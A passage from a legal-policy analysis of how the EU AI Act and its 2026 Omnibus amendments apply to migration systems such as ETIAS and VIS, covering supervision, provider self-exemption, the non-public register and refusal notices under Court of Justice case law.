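National data protection authorities supervise how border guards, consulates and police forces use the databases. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the central systems and EU agencies such as Frontex. These bodies can investigate, order corrections and hear complaints, and meet at least twice a year to coordinate. EU law requires audits at least every four years for SIS, VIS and interoperability, and at least every three years for the Entry/Exit System, ETIAS and ECRIS-TCN.

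A discriminatory profile could affect many applicants between two audits. Vavoula wants continuous supervision by permanent specialist teams that visit borders, immigration checks and visa offices, including those run by private companies. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency would train the teams, which would bring in lawyers, academics and civil society groups where they lacked expertise. She wants the teams to look for discrimination as well as privacy breaches, and finds support in *Ligue des droits humains*, where the Court expected monitoring to cover both.

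Access logs record who searched the databases, when and with what data, but Vavoula expects billions of them. They also show unlawful processing only after it has happened, when it may already have harmed a traveller. She suggests following selected people's data through the systems or tracking what particular users do, and thinks authorities might need their own AI to analyse the logs. Following selected people's data is probably her most practical idea, because even a small team could start with a few dozen refused applications and work backwards.

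Her other proposals need much more money, and continuous supervision would not be achievable without it. Statewatch cites a 2021 study by the European Data Protection Board in which 80% of national authorities lacked enough funding for their existing tasks. Vavoula suggests funding supervision at EU level and setting aside part of the databases' budgets for it.

ETIAS and VIS each have a fundamental rights guidance board that assesses how the screening rules affect fundamental rights, including privacy and non-discrimination, and issues recommendations. Each board's members come from the Fundamental Rights Agency, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the European Data Protection Board, Frontex's fundamental rights office and Frontex's consultative forum. The boards can see audits by the ETIAS Central Unit. The European Parliament had proposed an ethics board, but the legislators weakened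 the idea, and the guidance boards cannot carry out audits themselves.

Vavoula would use the boards as an early warning system. Members from the privacy bodies would learn how the profiles work and could alert colleagues who have the power to inspect. The boards' remit also includes discrimination and does not depend on whether data are personal, an advantage she does not develop. They could therefore question a profile that came from the repository's anonymous statistics, although Frontex could reject their advice.

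Market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act. National data protection authorities will fill this role for migration systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor will fill it for EU bodies. They can demand access to the information they need, receive reports of serious incidents and hear complaints from individuals. Vavoula welcomes the continuity because these authorities already know the databases, but fears that their staff shortages and focus on data protection will carry over into the new role.

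The Act also restricts how supervisors can access and share information. Statewatch notes that when a migration authority develops its own AI system, the technical documents stay on its premises and only inspectors with security clearance may see them. Before supervisors share information with each other, they must consult the authority that supplied it and the system's deployer. They may not pass on "sensitive operational data".

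The Omnibus has given data protection authorities more work. Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other national authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary. These bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask directly, but their requests under the Act about a border system will now normally go through the overstretched data protection authority.

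Even better supervisors could not enforce the high-risk requirements against an older database component until those requirements apply. A more direct remedy would be an earlier deadline for any AI in the repository, where data protection law offers the least protection. Vavoula does not propose one, and the legislators did not change the date when they rewrote the neighbouring paragraph in 2026.

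## Self-assessment, the non-public register and refusal notices

### Providers who classify and check their own systems

A system can appear in Annex III and still escape the high-risk duties. Under Article 6(3), its provider may declare that it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the four grounds on which a provider can rely:

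- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a preparatory task for one of the listed uses.

The provider needs nobody's approval, but it must document its reasoning before releasing the system, register the system, and hand over the documentation if a national authority asks for it.

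In her 2024 Verfassungsblog post, Vavoula predicts that providers will probably treat most AI systems in migration as not high-risk. Nobody can check this yet, because Article 6 does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. She mentions that a system that profiles people is always high-risk, but she gives too little weight to this limit on the exemption from high-risk status. Profiling, in EU data protection law, means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. Almost any tool that scores travellers for risk does this. Mohay (2025) points out in *Algorithmic immigration control?* that the ETIAS legislation defines its screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". If those rules count as AI, their provider cannot use the exemption.

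The exemption fits support tools better, such as software that translates documents or checks whether a visa file is complete. These may well outnumber the risk-scoring systems, so Vavoula could be right about "most" systems while the most dangerous ones stay on the list. But some support tools matter a great deal. A program that summarises asylum interviews does not evaluate the applicant, so its provider could call the work preparatory, but a caseworker who reads only the summary will not notice what it left out.

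A provider can also avoid the Act altogether by maintaining that its software is not AI, as Frontex has done for ETIAS. Whether the software is AI is the first question on the checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. A provider that decides it is not has nothing to register or document under the Act, so this route leaves less of a record than the route Vavoula criticises.

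Systems that remain high-risk must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. For most migration systems, Article 43(2) lets providers do this check themselves. Vavoula objects that this gives providers too much discretion and weakens accountability. The problem is worse when a ministry commissions its own software, because the ministry then counts as the provider and can classify, check and use the system.

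However, self-assessment also applies to systems that screen job applicants or score borrowers, so it does not single out foreigners for less protection than citizens. Biometric systems are a partial exception because the European Union's 2026 amendment lists remote biometric identification and emotion recognition among the systems that outside bodies may assess. A face search at the border may therefore need an outside assessment, but a visa risk score does not.

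The European Parliament wanted more scrutiny of the exemption. It proposed that a provider that considered its Annex III system harmless could send a reasoned notification to the competent authority. Vavoula regrets that the legislators dropped this proposal. The authority would have received the provider's argument without asking, whereas now it must request the documentation, which it can do only if it knows the system exists.

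Clear guidance would make weak exemptions easier to challenge. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on Article 6 with practical examples, and its guidance pages still refer only to the draft of May 2026. In December 2025, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency published a study of high-risk systems, which Vavoula had expected to help evaluate new migration technologies.

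### The non-public register

The Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, most of which is public. Article 49(4) puts systems for migration, asylum, border control and law enforcement in a "secure non-public section" and requires shorter entries for them. The table combines the rules on the European Commission's *Article 49* page with the fields listed in its *Annex VIII*.

| Who registers | What a migration entry contains | What it leaves out |
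|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the member states where it is available | Inputs and operating logic, any outside certificate, the declaration of conformity, instructions for use |
| Provider that has exempted its system | Contact details, the system's name, purpose and status | The ground for the exemption |
| Public authority using a high-risk system | Contact details and a link to the provider's entry | Summaries of the fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments |

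Vavoula writes that providers of migration systems need not enter the training data in the register. No provider in any field has to, because the register has no item for training data. The closest item is a "basic and concise description" of the system's inputs and logic, which migration entries omit.

Only the Commission and the national authorities named in Article 74(8) may see the non-public section. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises Frontex and eu-LISA, gets its role from Article 74(9), so on a literal reading it cannot look up their systems there. It could still ask the agencies about them directly.

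The main security argument for secrecy is that people can game a system they understand. Karaiskou and Vavoula acknowledge this argument when they explain why the ETIAS screening rules will not be public. It has some force. ETIAS applicants state their own occupation, so a builder who knew that builders attract attention could call himself a teacher. But the register has no field for individual screening rules, and the ETIAS legislation already sets out which traits those rules may use. Telling the public that a visa-scoring tool exists, who made it and what it is for would not help anyone cheat it. Secrecy makes more sense for a surveillance system, since smugglers might benefit from knowing where it is used.

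Vavoula replies with her broader complaint that the Act treats migration as policing, and calls the result a double standard for third-country nationals. Citizens face the same secrecy when the police investigate them, but they can look up the high-risk system involved when they apply for a job or a welfare benefit. A visa applicant is more like the benefit claimant than the suspect, because she has asked a public office for something and is not accused of a crime. A public entry would tell her lawyer which system to ask about, though it would not explain her own refusal.

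### What the Omnibus changed

In the *Afterword*, her Verfassungsblog post of December 2025, Vavoula criticised the Commission's Omnibus proposal because it would have let providers exempt their systems without registering them. Her criticism of the proposal was fair, but it does not apply to the law because the legislators did not adopt that change. Article 6(4) still requires registration, which the European Union's amendment describes as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

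The legislators shortened the entries for exempted systems by deleting the summary of the provider's grounds and the list of member states where the system is available. Migration entries never included the grounds, so the Omnibus removed only the list of member states from them. A Greek supervisor who finds an exempted visa tool in the register will not learn from the entry whether it is available in Greece. The authority using the tool does not have to register, because that duty covers only high-risk systems.

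The public probably gains nothing from the registration that the legislators kept, because Article 49(4), which requires registration in a non-public section, expressly covers exempted systems too. A campaigner could argue that exempted tools belong in the public section because the paragraph refers to "high-risk" systems, but then its mention of registrations for exempted systems would have no purpose.

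### From an ETIAS hit to a refusal

Suppose the young builder from the earlier example applies for an ETIAS authorisation. The steps below follow *Extrajudicial and judicial remedies in algorithm-assisted decision-making*.

He fills in an online form with his address, education and occupation, and answers questions about criminal convictions, travel to conflict zones and past orders to leave a country. The system also records his IP address. It compares his data with the EU's databases, Europol's data, two Interpol databases and a watchlist of people suspected of terrorism or serious crime, or thought likely to commit either. It finds no match. If he also matched no screening rule, he would receive his authorisation automatically, but he matches a rule for overstaying, which produces a hit.

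The ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex then checks by hand whether the hit is correct. This check can catch mistaken identity in a database match, but it is much less useful against a bad profile, because the builder does have the age, sex, job and city in the rule. The Central Unit therefore forwards his file to the ETIAS National Unit of the responsible member state.

An officer there must assess him individually and may not refuse him automatically because of the profile. The officer can ask for more documents and, in exceptional cases, invite him to an interview. Karaiskou and Vavoula object that the law does not require the officer to consider facts about the applicant or use standard criteria. An officer could meet the requirement for manual review by glancing at the file and agreeing with the system.

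Automation bias and selective adherence make this more likely, because the officer opens a file that the system has already marked as a possible risk. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite empirical studies of both effects. An officer who suspects young builders of planning to work illegally may take the hit as confirmation and treat a vague travel plan as further proof.

Automation bias could also weaken with experience. If nearly all travellers flagged by profiling turn out to be harmless, officers may learn to approve them. But they will rarely get the feedback to learn this. The Entry/Exit System will show when an approved traveller overstays, but not when a refused traveller would have been harmless. ETIAS has not started, so nobody knows which effect will be stronger.

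In this example the officer refuses, and the builder receives a standard form by email. It names the responsible unit, explains how to appeal and gives contacts for data protection requests. It also states a ground from a fixed list. Some grounds are concrete, such as missing an interview, but his is only that he poses an illegal immigration risk. The officer must also fill in a free-text box with the facts and further reasons. The form does not require the officer to mention that a profile flagged the builder. The general information that the ETIAS legislation requires for the public website does not mention profiling or automated decisions either.

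### What the Court of Justice requires

The free-text box reflects the Court of Justice's ruling in *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020), which concerned two visa refusals based on risks to public policy, internal security or public health. The court held that ticking a ground on a fixed list was not enough, and that the authority must also give the essence of its reasons.

*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) dealt with automated screening more directly. The Court held that a person flagged by airline passenger screening must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court. The authority need not reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, and the person must be able to do the same unless State security is at risk.

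That judgment concerned a different law, but Mohay argues that its safeguards may extend further, and concludes that ETIAS lacks some safeguards and may endanger the right to an effective judicial remedy. Karaiskou and Vavoula infer from the judgment that authorities would also have to tell applicants about the automated processing of their data and explain its result in each case. The duty to disclose the processing follows fairly naturally, since nobody can understand criteria without knowing that they exist. The duty to explain the individual result is less certain, because the Court allowed authorities to keep the criteria secret at that stage.

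Whether the builder can answer the refusal depends largely on what the officer writes in the box. If the reason is "You gave no evidence of a job to return to", he can respond with a contract. "Our assessment identified a risk" gives him nothing specific to answer and would probably breach *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* The form therefore allows a lawful refusal but does not ensure one. Karaiskou and Vavoula warn that the screening rules may be impossible to contest. That seems too strong for someone who reaches a court, because ordinary overstaying does not threaten State security and he should therefore be able to see the rule there. But he would have to sue from abroad, under the law of the state that refused him, to find out whether he has a case.

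Karaiskou and Vavoula also fear that some member states will expand the exception for State security by treating the databases as security tools and withholding evidence in ordinary immigration cases. They would limit the exception to cases such as profiles linked to terrorism.

### Why visa refusals reveal less

Under the revised VIS, a national authority examines every visa application, with or without a hit. The profile's influence is harder to trace than under ETIAS, though the procedure sounds safer, because the consulate weighs a hit together with the purpose of the trip and whether the applicant can pay for it.

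The legislators did not adapt the refusal form to profiling. It has 17 boxes, and according to Karaiskou and Vavoula any of four could conceal a profile hit:

- a threat to public policy or internal security;
- a threat to public health;
- a threat to a member state's international relations;
- reasonable doubts that the applicant will leave before the visa expires.

The form has a section for additional remarks, but filling it in does not appear to be mandatory. An applicant who asks to see her data may also learn little, because the authority can withhold the reasoned opinions that officials wrote while reviewing her application. It can even keep back its reasons for withholding them, in which case she must exercise her rights through the data protection authority.

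Karaiskou and Vavoula conclude that access to the courts "appears to be blocked" for these applicants. They give too little weight to *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, a judgment they rely on, which was itself about visas. A consulate that ticks the internal security box must already give the essence of its reasons, even if the form does not prompt it to. The applicant can challenge a tick without reasons, but she may still never learn that a profile was involved.

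### Proposals for refusal notices and corrections

Karaiskou and Vavoula want the content of a refusal notice to depend on what caused the hit. If an applicant's data matched a record in a database, the notice should name the database and the member state that entered the record, unless the database's rules forbid it. The proposal to name the database follows a recommendation by the European Data Protection Supervisor.

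The proposal would help because the records contain many errors and are sometimes abused. Officials misspell names and guess unknown birth dates. Eurodac staff cannot alter a registration number, so a mistake can leave one person with two records. Some governments have used Interpol notices to pursue political opponents abroad. The ETIAS form already identifies two types of SIS alert and any negative opinion from another member state. But a dissident whom ETIAS flags because of an Interpol notice could still receive a refusal that does not mention Interpol, so she could not dispute the notice or explain why her government issued it.

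For a profile hit, Karaiskou and Vavoula propose that the notice explain in plain language the logic of the system and the hit, without revealing the risk indicators, and give the facts and legal grounds the officer considered. The officer's own reasons would probably help the builder most, because he can answer a doubt about his job or travel plans with documents. If he learns only that he resembles people who overstayed, he has little to rebut, since the resemblance is real.

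For visa refusals, the authors propose using the remarks section to disclose whether automated processing played a part, and then requiring the same details as for ETIAS. This modest change would clearly benefit applicants by telling them when there is an automated result to contest.

Their last proposal is for guidelines that say which unit handles which requests to correct or delete ETIAS data. An applicant may send a request to either the Central Unit or the responsible National Unit, and whichever receives it must reply within 30 days and explain any refusal in writing. The authors welcome the chance for applicants to approach an EU body directly, which is new for these databases, and expect many applicants to make mistakes when they enter their own data. But they fear that the Central Unit will pass requests on in bulk without examining them, and find it unclear how an applicant would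 challenge a refusal by that unit.

Past figures give little reason to expect a large number of requests. Between September 2011 and December 2015, people made only a few dozen requests to see their data in VIS. One reason may be that few knew they could. Of about 570 visa applicants interviewed for a Fundamental Rights Agency study, only 11% said that the application form had informed them how authorities would process their data. Guidelines could still prevent duplicated work, but whichever unit receives a request should keep its existing duty to answer it. Correcting wrong records would not help the builder, whose data are accurate. People who are refused because they fit a bad profile need better reasons for the refusal.

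### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people the right to a clear explanation of some decisions that an authority or company bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

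According to an opinion piece hosted by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right in Article 86 may have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar one. Article 86 could add more than this suggests for ETIAS refusals, because the data protection right mainly concerns decisions made without human involvement, whereas Article 86 also applies when an officer decides with the help of an AI system's output.

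However, the right does not apply where EU or national law restricts it, or to safety components of critical infrastructure, according to *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. A member state could therefore limit explanations of border decisions on security grounds. The builder would also have to show that the refusal was based on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the authority might reply that a fixed rule flagged him and an officer made the decision. If the system is an older database component, he may have to wait until the end of 2030 to use the right.

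Article 26(11) would help the builder use his right to an explanation, because it requires those who use high-risk systems in decisions about people to tell those people. Its special rule for law enforcement does not mention migration, whereas the Act's rules on the register treat the two fields together. But the duty to inform and the right to an explanation apply only if the system is classified as high-risk, so the builder has neither if the provider has validly exempted the system under Article 6(3).
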